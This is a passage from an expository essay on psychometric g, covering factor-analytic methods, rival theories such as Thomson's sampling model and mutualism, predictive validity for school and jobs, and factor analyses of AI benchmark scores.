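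Many researchers instead calculate g as the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores that has the largest possible variance when the squares of the weights add up to 1. This component summarizes the scores themselves, so it includes what is specific to each test, whereas a common factor is a latent variable that accounts only for what the tests share.

In the example of four tests, the first component accounts for 57% of the total variance, but g accounts for 43.5%. The tests' loadings on the component are 0.83, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.65, and the weakest test's loading exceeds its g loading by the most. The first component also accounted for more variance than the general factor in real data. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, analysed the scores of 433 adults on small batteries drawn from 42 tests. The general factor accounted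 for about 40% of the variance with two factor methods and 52% with principal components. Major also cites a review of articles from 1994 to 2006 in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses had used the first component as g. Principal components and factor analysis find the same general direction in the data only when every test has the same amount of specific variance, as the statistician Radford Neal noted in a comment on dynomight's essay.

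A simple case shows how the component's share depends on the correlations. Suppose that each of k tests correlates with every other at r. The best weights are then equal, at 1/√k each. The variance of the weighted sum is 1 + (k − 1)r, and the total variance of k standardised tests is k, so the component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the general factor, calculated as the first principal component, accounts for 46% of the variance in their standardized scores. It accounts for 82% if they correlate at 0.8, and 10% even if they are unrelated. When the correlations are equal, this share depends only on their size and the number of tests.

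If all the correlations between tests are positive, the first component has a positive loading on every test. This follows from the Perron-Frobenius theorem about positive matrices, and it can also be shown informally. The variance of a weighted sum of test scores includes the square of each weight and, for each pair of tests, their correlation multiplied by both weights. If some weights were negative and others positive, some of those products would reduce the variance. Making all the weights positive would increase the variance without changing the squares, so the original weights can't have given the largest variance.

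Finding a "general" component on which every test loads positively therefore adds no information beyond the positive manifold. Suppose that two verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.8, as do two spatial tests, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.1. The four tests then measure two nearly separate abilities. Yet the first component still has equal positive loadings on all four and accounts for 50% of the variance, a larger share than it does for ten tests that all correlate at 0.4. Spearman's check does detect the departure from a single factor, because its three products are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, and a single factor would make them equal.

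### Thurstone and the freedom to rotate

With more than one factor, the correlations no longer determine the loadings. Two quite different sets of loadings reproduce the correlations among these verbal and spatial tests equally well:

| | General | Verbal versus spatial | Verbal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Reading | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Paper folding | 0.67 | -0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
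| Block rotation | 0.67 | -0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The first pair of columns describes a general factor and a contrast between verbal and spatial skill, while the second pair describes two abilities and no general factor. Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the results gives the correlation between the tests. For vocabulary and reading, both pairs of columns give 0.8 to within rounding. Statisticians call the change from one pair to the other a rotation, because if each test is a point on a graph whose axes are the two factors, the change turns the axes by 45 degrees and leaves the points in place.

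Thurstone, whose definition of intelligence featured in the 1921 symposium, used this freedom to argue against Spearman. He proposed rotating the axes until each test loaded highly on a few factors and near zero on the rest, which he called simple structure. In the 1930s he applied the method to 56 tests taken by 240 students and described seven primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial ability. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later made rotation a main argument against g. *The dependability of general-factor loadings* (Floyd, Shands and colleagues, 2009) recounts his conclusion that the general factor was a statistical artefact.

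Gould was right that the correlations can't determine where the axes belong. But rotation can't remove the correlations between verbal and spatial tests. In most batteries those correlations are much higher than 0.1, and factors with simple structure then fit well only if they are allowed to correlate. Thurstone came to accept correlated factors. If verbal tests in the example correlated with spatial ones at 0.5, the two abilities would correlate at 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The abilities would then correlate positively, as the tests do, and researchers could extract a general factor from the correlations among abilities.

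### Three levels of ability

John Carroll, an American psychologist, reanalysed more than 460 data sets and in 1993 proposed a hierarchy with three levels. Narrow abilities such as spelling or memory span are at the bottom, a few broad abilities are in the middle, and g is at the top. Test publishers now mostly follow a version called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which has about ten broad abilities. The best known are fluid ability (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallised ability (using acquired knowledge). Others include processing speed, short-term memory and visual processing.

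The model combines Spearman's general factor, g, with abilities like Thurstone's, but John Horn, one of the researchers it is named after, opposed including a top level for g (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026, *More Than "Just 1 g"*). Horn considered g a hodgepodge whose content depended on the tests in the battery. Carroll kept g, but Floyd and colleagues quote him conceding that a higher-order factor is "'colored' or 'flavored' by its ingredients".

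Fluid ability is often so close to g that researchers can't separate them statistically, yet vocabulary and other knowledge tests usually have the highest loadings on g. A three-level model can explain this, because a test's loading on g is the broad ability's loading on g multiplied by the test's loading on that ability. Suppose fluid ability loads 1.0 on g and a matrix puzzle loads 0.6 on fluid ability, while crystallised ability loads 0.8 on g and a vocabulary test loads 0.85 on crystallised ability. The puzzle's loading on g is then 0.60 and the vocabulary test's is 0.68. Sarraf and colleagues report this pattern in real data, with crystallised ability more strongly linked to its tests than fluid ability is to its own. They argue that the pattern calls for two kinds of g, which is a theory about causes that goes beyond the arithmetic.

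A bifactor model treats each score as the sum of a part due to g, a part due to one group factor such as verbal ability, and a part specific to the test. The group factors are uncorrelated with g, so the verbal factor represents what verbal tests share apart from g. In the hierarchical model, g affects verbal tests only through verbal ability, so the ratio of the g part to the verbal part is the same for every verbal test. The bifactor model lets that ratio vary from test to test, so it can fit the same data at least as well. A slightly better fit is therefore weak evidence that it is the more accurate description.

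### How many factors to keep

Researchers use several rules to decide how many factors a battery of tests contains. The Kaiser rule keeps every component whose variance is greater than 1, the variance of a single standardised test. Raymond Cattell's scree test plots the variances in descending order and keeps those before the curve flattens. Parallel analysis keeps only components with more variance than would be expected from random data with the same number of people and tests.

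These rules can give different results because they use different standards for keeping a factor. In the earlier example of two verbal and two spatial tests, suppose that tests of the same kind instead correlate at 0.7 and tests of different kinds at 0.5. The four components then have variances of 2.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and the Kaiser rule keeps one. But the products in Spearman's check are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.25, so one factor can't reproduce the correlations. A significance test would detect the second factor in a large enough sample but might miss it in a small one, so two researchers could reach different answers about the same abilities because one tested more people.

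Publishers also have a reason to prefer more factors, since each one gives them another score to report. In 2007, Thomas Frazier and Eric Youngstrom applied stricter rules for how many factors to retain to data from commercial intelligence tests, and found significantly fewer factors than the developers claimed. Major, who describes their work, adds that a model needs at least three subtests for each factor, so a battery would need 30 subtests to represent all ten broad abilities in the CHC model. Published studies use a median of 11. The number of broad abilities is therefore much less certain than the positive manifold, which doesn't depend on such a rule.

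### Whether different batteries give the same g

In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared three batteries of 11 to 17 tests, all taken by adults in the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. They calculated a general factor for each battery, and the correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. This is evidence against Horn's view that g is just a mixture of whatever tests a psychologist chooses, because different batteries should then give different general factors.

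Johnson, Jan te Nijenhuis and Thomas Bouchard repeated the comparison in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which had few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. The correlations between the batteries' g factors were all at least 0.95, except for some involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar matrix puzzles. The lowest was 0.77. A narrow battery therefore gives a somewhat different g, as Horn's argument implies, but broad batteries give nearly the same g even when their contents differ greatly.

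These correlations are between latent variables, from which the model has removed error and specific skills. The IQ scores that one person gets on two tests agree less closely. Major estimated that a general factor calculated from eight tests correlates with the true g at about 0.92 on average, and one calculated from two tests at 0.79.

The loadings of individual tests are also fairly stable, but less so. Robert L. Thorndike took 17 tests from a battery for American aircrew and inserted each in turn into six different sets of eight tests. The loadings from one set correlated with those from another at a median of 0.85 (range 0.52 to 0.94). Floyd and colleagues did something similar with 1,409 young adults and 95 small batteries. Loadings depended mainly on the test itself, and were highly consistent once the researchers excluded principal components and reduced the effect of which tests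 were in the battery.

### Evidence from 31 non-Western nations

Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, tested whether g might be a product of Western schooling, since most early data came from Europe and North America. They found 97 existing samples from non-industrialised countries, covering 52,340 people. A single factor emerged from 71 of the samples, and 23 of the other 26 produced several factors that themselves shared one general factor. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, similar to Western results.

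This is strong evidence against the idea that only Western populations show a general factor. It doesn't settle whether the tests cover everything those societies regard as intelligence, such as the prudence valued in Zimbabwe, because a factor can only summarise the tests that were given. The study also can't be used to rank countries. According to a passage from it preserved on the annotation site Hypothes.is (2019), comparing levels of ability would require measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in each group. Two groups can have identical correlations among their scores even if one finds every question harder because of an awkward translation.

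### Predicting results at school and work

School results are the outcome that g predicts best. The American Psychological Association's task force put the correlation between IQ scores and school grades at about 0.5. Correlations between latent variables are higher. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and in 2007 reported a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and a general factor of examination results at 16. Kaufman (2012) compared the g from cognitive tests with the g from tests of reading, writing and mathematics in two American samples of 2,520 and 4,969 young people. The two correlated at 0.83 on average, so they are closely related but not the same. Some of this agreement is expected because intelligence tests and school examinations contain similar tasks, and Binet designed the first intelligence tests with schools in mind.

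Estimates of how well intelligence tests predict job performance have fallen sharply. For years textbooks gave a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, reduced it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) then combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reported a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. The newest synthesis, which covers more than 109,000 workers, also puts the correlation at less than half the textbook value, according to Dolan (2026) in *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed*.

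If scores follow a bell curve, someone who guesses that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen workers does the job better will be right 67% of the time when the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.51, and 57% of the time when it is 0.22, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The professional body SIOP reports in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* that structured interviews may be the strongest predictor instead.

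Much of the dispute concerns a correction for range restriction. Employers tend to hire the better applicants, so employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores, and this lowers the correlation between scores and job performance. If the observed correlation is 0.25 and applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as employees', the standard formula raises it to 0.36. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviewers applied such corrections too freely. Many studies test people who are already in the job, and if the employer didn't hire them on the basis of the test, there may be little restriction to correct.

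*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the corrections for these studies and rejects the claim that cognitive ability predicts much less than researchers had thought. An employer who selects on education, for instance, also selects on ability without giving a test. But Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, found that some researchers overcorrected because they compared employees with the whole national population when they should have used recent local applicants. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, still support using the tests for hiring and admissions.

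How well general ability predicts job performance also depends on how performance is measured. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a large US Army study in which general ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with proficiency at soldiering tasks, after correction for range restriction. Ratings also reflect effort, discipline and how well people get on with the rater. Most studies of job performance rely on ratings, so the low recent estimates may reflect how well general ability predicts a supervisor's opinion more than how well it predicts proficiency at the work.

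## Rival explanations of the general factor

Explaining the general factor requires knowing whether it causes people's scores or only summarises them, though an employer can use the scores to choose workers without knowing why they predict anything. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* with thermometers and economic indexes. If someone reads several cheap thermometers in many places, a factor analysis of the readings will yield one factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many figures that rise and fall together, but it doesn't make any company more successful.

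*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the summary "psychometric g" and the supposed cause "psychological g". Most of the dispute is about psychological g. Someone can believe in it without believing that a single organ or brain process produces intelligence. A reader of dynomight's essay points out that sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all heat an object, and that its temperature has the same effects whatever produced it. Similarly, g could be the sum of many influences, each of which improves performance on every test.

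### From correlations to a cause

A single variable that affects every test would explain the positive correlations among tests (the positive manifold), but other arrangements can produce the same correlations. The usual argument for a single cause, that something must explain the positive manifold, therefore doesn't show that one exists.

Physical tests show a similar pattern. Dynomight examined a study of 283 male college students in Michigan, in which most tests of strength and fitness correlated positively and none correlated negatively. These correlations can arise without a single organ for fitness, because muscle, a healthy heart and regular exercise each help with several of the tests.

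Gould gave a more extreme example in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). His age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies all increased over ten years. A factor analysis of the five would produce a large first component with no physical meaning, which proves that such a component need not have one. But the example is a poor analogy for test scores, because the five figures correlate through their shared rise over time, and adults who take a test battery in the same month share no such trend.

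### Thomson's sampling model

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a closer rival to Spearman's explanation in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916). He used 145 dice to imitate ten tests. For each imaginary boy, he threw all the dice, and the boy's score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to it. Of the dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards two to five. No die counted towards all ten tests, so the tests had no general factor.

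Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to simulate the test scores of 36 boys. The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor, averaging 1.04 on a criterion that should equal 1 when a general factor is present. Thomson estimated that it would take more than 1,000 boys to distinguish his correlations from those of a similar battery with a real general factor.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. In later versions Thomson left them to chance. Suppose that the mind contains N small processes, which he called bonds, and that they vary independently from person to person, each with a variance of 1. A test adds up a random selection of m of them, so its variance is m. The covariance of two tests (their correlation before anyone standardises the scores) is the number of processes they share. If the tests use m₁ and m₂ processes, they will share m₁m₂/N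 on average. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √m₁ and √m₂, gives the expected correlation:

r = (m₁m₂/N) / √(m₁m₂) = √(m₁m₂) / N

With 1,000 processes, a test that uses 640 and a test that uses 360 share about 230, and their expected correlation is 0.48. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 gives the same correlation. For a test that uses m of N processes, √(m/N) takes the place of the loading. Two more tests that use 490 and 250 processes would have loadings of 0.7 and 0.5, and the four tests would reproduce every correlation in the earlier example of Spearman's model. The actual overlap varies by chance, but with 1,000 processes this typically changes the correlation by only about 0.015, which is less than the error in estimating it from 1,000 people.

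Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) conclude in *Measuring mental capacity* that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that something other than correlations might distinguish them. If there is one factor, people's expected scores on all the tests must lie along a straight line, but they need not if there are many independent processes. Error and test-specific skills would scatter real scores around the line, making the difference hard to see.

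An intervention could be more informative, because disabling one of Thomson's processes would lower scores only on the tests that use it, whereas weakening a single general cause would lower scores on every test in proportion to its loading on the general factor.

Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised three objections to the sampling model. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they should need few processes. Some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while similar ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, which is surprising if each process serves many tests. In their 2017 review, van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the facts behind these objections are robust. They also think some overlap between tests is inevitable, because it seems impossible to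 write a test that measures only one thing.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's theory restates Spearman's. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the number of bonds a test uses is equivalent to its loading on g. The objection is right about the algebra, but the two theories still have different implications for people. If Thomson was right, two people with the same overall ability could have very different strengths, and no single property of the brain would equal g.

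### Mutualism

In Thomson's model, tests overlap in the processes they measure, but the processes are unrelated, so tests that each measured a single, different process would not correlate. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes instead that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow. For instance, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, which in turn make memory more efficient. The paper compares the mind to a lake, where many measures of health may improve together because the species in it affect one another.

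They adapted their equation from one that biologists use for animal populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the speed at which ability xᵢ grows. The first term on the right describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit, Kᵢ, with aᵢ setting the pace. The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth stops when

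xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

An adult's level of each ability is therefore that ability's own limit plus the amount the other abilities add. It does not depend on starting levels or early growth rates.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The abilities' limits were uncorrelated, and every ability helped every other with a strength of 0.05. The adult scores correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. Solving the equations for this case shows why. Each ability ends at (Kᵢ + 0.2S)/1.05, where Kᵢ is that ability's limit and S is the sum of the person's 16 limits. Since S is the same for all of one person's abilities, it raises or lowers them together. Yet S isn't a single cause, because one person may owe a high total to memory, another to language and a third to having no weak points.

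If g arises this way, no single measure of the brain should correlate perfectly with it. Correlations between abilities should also be low in infancy and rise during development. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of infants aged 7 and 12 months in which these correlations were much lower than in older children, though tests for infants measure rather different things.

Later results are less favourable to mutualism. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) examined data from 5,200 people and found that the strength of g rose only weakly between the ages of 2.5 and about 10. Much of that rise may have come from differences in the number of subtests. Mutualists can answer that the abilities become correlated before 2.5, as they do in a 2006 simulation that raised the strength of the help between abilities to 0.065. But at that strength, with 16 abilities, the equations give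 correlations of 0.99 between adult scores, far above those in real test batteries, so this answer needs a more complicated version of the model.

Mutualism also implies that people who are good at one thing should later improve faster at another. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model described the changes better than a g model.

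Measurement error could produce a similar pattern even if one ability lay behind both tests. Someone with a high vocabulary score and a mediocre reasoning score may have had a bad day on the reasoning test, and would then tend to score higher on it next time. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the result with 227 children aged 6 to 8. They also simulated data of similar size and found that their method could have favoured the rival models almost every time if those had been true. This makes measurement error a less likely explanation, though the studies observed growth without intervening in it.

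### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They argue that most tests require executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to words, numbers or shapes. In their view, scores on different kinds of test correlate because the tests share executive processes.

Thomson's processes add up, so a strong one can compensate for a weak one. In process overlap theory, a weak executive process is a bottleneck. Suppose a spatial puzzle has an executive step and a spatial step, and a person must get both right. If someone succeeds at the executive step half the time, raising their spatial success rate from 80% to 90% increases the share of puzzles they solve from 40% to 45%. If they succeed at the executive step 95% of the time, the same spatial improvement increases it from 76%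 to about 86%. Spatial skill makes more difference when executive processes are strong, so tests of different kinds should correlate less among people of high ability. The ordinary one-factor model doesn't predict this, because it gives a test the same loading at every level of g.

Spearman thought that g mattered less at high levels of ability, and in 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported much higher correlations among subtests in low-IQ groups than in high-IQ groups. But van der Maas and colleagues reported in 2006 that studies hadn't replicated this effect consistently, and listed several ways a test battery can create or hide it. For example, if a test is too easy, able people all score near the maximum, and their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with their scores on other tests.

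The theory also predicts that tests with heavy executive demands will have the highest g loadings. This prediction fits the finding that fluid ability is often nearly identical to g. It fits less well with the high loadings of vocabulary tests, since recalling a word's meaning requires little working memory.

### Reification and the "statistical myth"

Gould accused believers in g of reification, the error of treating an abstraction as a thing. *The Fundamental Intuition* (Cato Unbound, 2007), by the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, makes a similar criticism. It compares g to longitude, whose zero line was set by convention and which navigators find useful without expecting to see the line on the ground. Thomson wrote in 1950 that he would not object to factors if psychologists admitted that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index.

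Carroll, who placed g at the top of his three-level hierarchy, defended factor analysis against Gould. Tredoux cites him to support the view that it is unclear what is wrong with reification, and adds that Thomson's theory merely reifies many bonds instead of one factor. Scientists often propose an unseen cause before they can identify it. Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors from counts of pea plants in the 1860s, and biologists identified DNA as the material of heredity only in the 1940s. But other kinds of evidence confirmed Mendel's inference. Gould's accusation of reification is fair against anyone who treats a factor analysis as that confirmation.

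Jensen looked for confirmation outside the tests, and one of his tools was the method of correlated vectors, which Jensen (1999) describes in *Reply to Rushton on Jensen on Intelligence-g-Factor*. The method correlates the g loadings of the tests in a battery with some other property of those tests, such as heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. Jensen found correlations above 0.5 between g loadings and heritability in several data sets, so the tests that best measure g also tend to be the most heritable.

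This is evidence that g is related to biology, but not that it is a single cause. Van der Maas and colleagues reproduced the result with their mutualism model by adding very small genetic correlations, below 0.1, between the limits of different abilities. They also note that Jensen acknowledged g might not correspond to any single process.

Shalizi updated Thomson's argument in a 2007 essay called *g, a Statistical Myth*. He made the algebraic point that positive correlations guarantee a general component, and he simulated 11 tests that drew on 500 shared and 500 specific abilities, all independent of one another. A single factor explained about 30% of the variance.

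*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* (2013), a long reply to Shalizi on a pseudonymous blog, accuses him of misstating key facts and leaving out the best evidence for g. It denies that tests correlate because psychologists select the ones that do. Thurstone, for example, set out to measure separate abilities and still had to accept that they were correlated. The reply also argues that if g were only an average of many independent abilities, different test batteries should give different general factors, whereas the factors from broad batteries are almost identical.

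That last argument doesn't work against random sampling. Two tests have an expected correlation of √(m₁m₂)/N whether they are in the same battery or different ones, so one factor fits all the tests together and the batteries' general factors correlate at 1. Batteries would give different factors only if there were few processes, or if each battery drew on a different part of the mind. But the simulation doesn't show that g has no single cause, and Shalizi didn't offer it as a realistic account of thought. Thomson had already warned in 1916 against concluding that general ability is a fiction.

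### Evidence from genes and training

In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues estimated how far the same genetic differences affect performance on different cognitive tests. They used data on seven tests from UK Biobank, a large British health database, with between about 11,000 and 332,000 people per test. On average, a general genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance in a test, and influences specific to that test accounted for the other 42%.

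The result rules out the idea that the correlations come only from shared schooling or familiarity with tests. It is consistent with a single cause, because a gene that raised g would raise every score. But genes that act on separate abilities could also produce a general genetic factor, if improvement in one ability then helped the others develop. Genetic correlations can also arise from how people choose partners. If people with large vocabularies tend to have children with people who reason well, their children inherit both advantages together, even if no gene affects both.

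The effects of individual genes would better distinguish mutualism from a single causal g. In the mutualism model with 16 abilities, a gene that raises the limit of one ability improves that ability six times as much as each of the others. A gene that acts through a single g should affect every test in proportion to the test's loading on g. A reader of dynomight's essay who defends a causal g describes a genetic study that kept only variants with such proportional effects. The reader doubts that the study had enough data to detect small departures from proportionality.

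Training studies test the same question experimentally. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed 87 publications on training working memory, which correlates strongly with g. People improved on tasks similar to those they had practised, but the review found no convincing evidence that they improved at reasoning or other less similar skills. This counts against the hope that practising one central process will raise general ability. A believer in a single cause can reply that practice improves only the part of a score specific to the task and does not change g.

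In the 16-ability model, mutualism predicts little transfer. Raising one ability's limit enough to improve that ability by 0.3 standard deviations improves each of the others by only 0.05. A trial would need more than 6,000 people in each group to detect so small an effect reliably. If training raises an ability without raising its limit, even the original gain will fade, because the final level depends only on the limits and how strongly the abilities help each other. Most training trials therefore can't separate the theories, and mutualism is hard to refute with them.

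### Differences between people and the workings of one person

All the correlations behind g describe differences between people. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and no general factor, but people could still reason as well as they do now. The psychologist Denny Borsboom therefore argues that a factor found between people need not correspond to anything inside each of them. *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested* applies this to the claim that g measures an ability that evolved in all humans. Humans evolved the ability to walk on two legs, and they also differ in how fast they run, but a factor that summarises differences in running speed wouldn't explain how anyone walks.

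Patterns between people can be the reverse of those within one person. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so across people speed goes with accuracy. But when any one typist speeds up, they make more errors. Peter Molenaar, a Dutch psychologist, has shown that the two kinds of pattern are guaranteed to match only if everyone follows the same process and its statistical properties don't change over time. Children who are learning don't meet the second condition.

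For a 2020 study, Florian Schmiedek and colleagues gave 101 young adults nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The general factor was much less prominent in the ups and downs of one person's scores than in the differences between people, and the structure of those ups and downs varied from person to person.

This doesn't refute a causal g. Engine size helps to explain why some cars accelerate faster and pull heavier loads than others, but a car's engine size doesn't change from day to day. Records of a single car's performance would show the effects of fuel, weather and worn tyres, but not of engine size.

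## The general factor in populations of AI models

Spearman's method works on any group of test-takers, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to AI models, using benchmarks instead of school examinations. Scores on different benchmarks almost always correlate positively. The first factor or component usually accounts for well over half of the variance, compared with about 46% in the human samples that Warne and Burningham collected. But companies build each new model to beat the last, borrow one another's methods and know many of the tests in advance. Each of these practices can strengthen the correlations, and none has an equivalent in human populations.

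In an early study from 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 large language models (LLMs), which are systems that learn to predict text, on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

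In a first version of the work in 2023, Ilić put the first factor's share at 85%. That version used different data, mainly the scores of 1,232 models on a leaderboard that then had only a few benchmarks, all multiple-choice. Scores on similar tests correlate more strongly, so the first factor's share is larger when the tests are alike. The tests in the published study were chosen to cover four kinds of ability, so its figure of 66% is more informative.

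### Larger and newer samples

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran a public leaderboard for open models until March 2025. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used its scores for 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles, such as keeping track of shuffled objects or spotting sarcasm. The correlation between pairs of sets averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Kearns kept five factors, and the largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared.

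In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, using more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They compared six possible structures, ranging from one ability behind all the answers to six unrelated abilities. They preferred a bifactor structure, which combines a general factor with a group factor for each benchmark. It predicted withheld answers slightly better than the simpler structures, with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for six unrelated factors and 0.23 for a single factor. Some of the more flexible structures still fit well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's name is a rough guide to which of its questions belong together.

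The open leaderboard included few of the leading commercial models, but Artificial Analysis tests those too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the Artificial Analysis results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the same firm's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 model configurations, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks Zhu selected. Among those 96, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance.

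The highest and lowest figures come from very different batteries. Krakauer compiled published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the first component explained 90% of the variance among the 19 that had results on five well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explained only about half of the variance in a battery that also covers video, computer use and a factory-building game. Epoch AI estimated each of the many missing scores from the five most similar cases, which adds some uncertainty.

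| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | One of three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | About 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% of total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% of total variance |
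| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Principal components | 79.4% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Factor analysis | 74.5% of shared variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Principal components | About half of total variance |

The percentages in the last column don't all measure the same thing. In Zhu's data the total variance is 12, one unit per benchmark. The three factors Zhu extracted account for 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 of those units. The largest factor therefore accounts for 74.5% of the shared variance (the 10.45 units the three factors explain together) but only 65% of the total. The first principal component of the same scores accounts for 79.4% of the total.

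The studies also disagree on how many factors there are. Zhu's main rule, parallel analysis, kept only one, because the second component had a variance of 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57 set by random data. But the first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, so the second accounted for more than a third of the remainder. Random data have no large first component, so parallel analysis makes it hard for a second factor to pass whenever the first is strong. Another criterion favoured four factors in the same data. Aviya Maimon and colleagues used the lenient Kaiser rule and a variance threshold, and found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

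### Later models are better at almost everything

Psychologists compare a child with others of the same age because differences in age can make unrelated traits correlate. In a sample of children aged 5 to 15, for example, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Most samples of AI models mix ages in this way.

Release date can take the place of g in the one-factor model. If two benchmarks have nothing in common except that both improve over time, their correlation is the product of their correlations with release date. Krakauer finds that a straight-line trend over time accounts for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The correlations with release date are the square roots of these figures, 0.69 and 0.85, so time alone would make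 the two benchmarks correlate at about 0.58.

The five benchmarks in that battery correlate at 0.82 on average. After Krakauer subtracted the trend from every score, the average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models that scored well for their date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

Zhu made a similar adjustment to the newer data. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' positions on the first factor, and removing the date trend reduced that factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point fall was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set before the analysis. The 95% interval runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall, so the data are compatible with release date having no effect on the share or a very large one.

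As a robustness check, Zhu kept only the best setting of each model, which reduced the sample from 96 to 89. The first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, a bigger change than adjusting for date had made in the full sample. In the smaller sample, adjusting for date lowered the share by 24.1 percentage points. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the general factor was large in every version.

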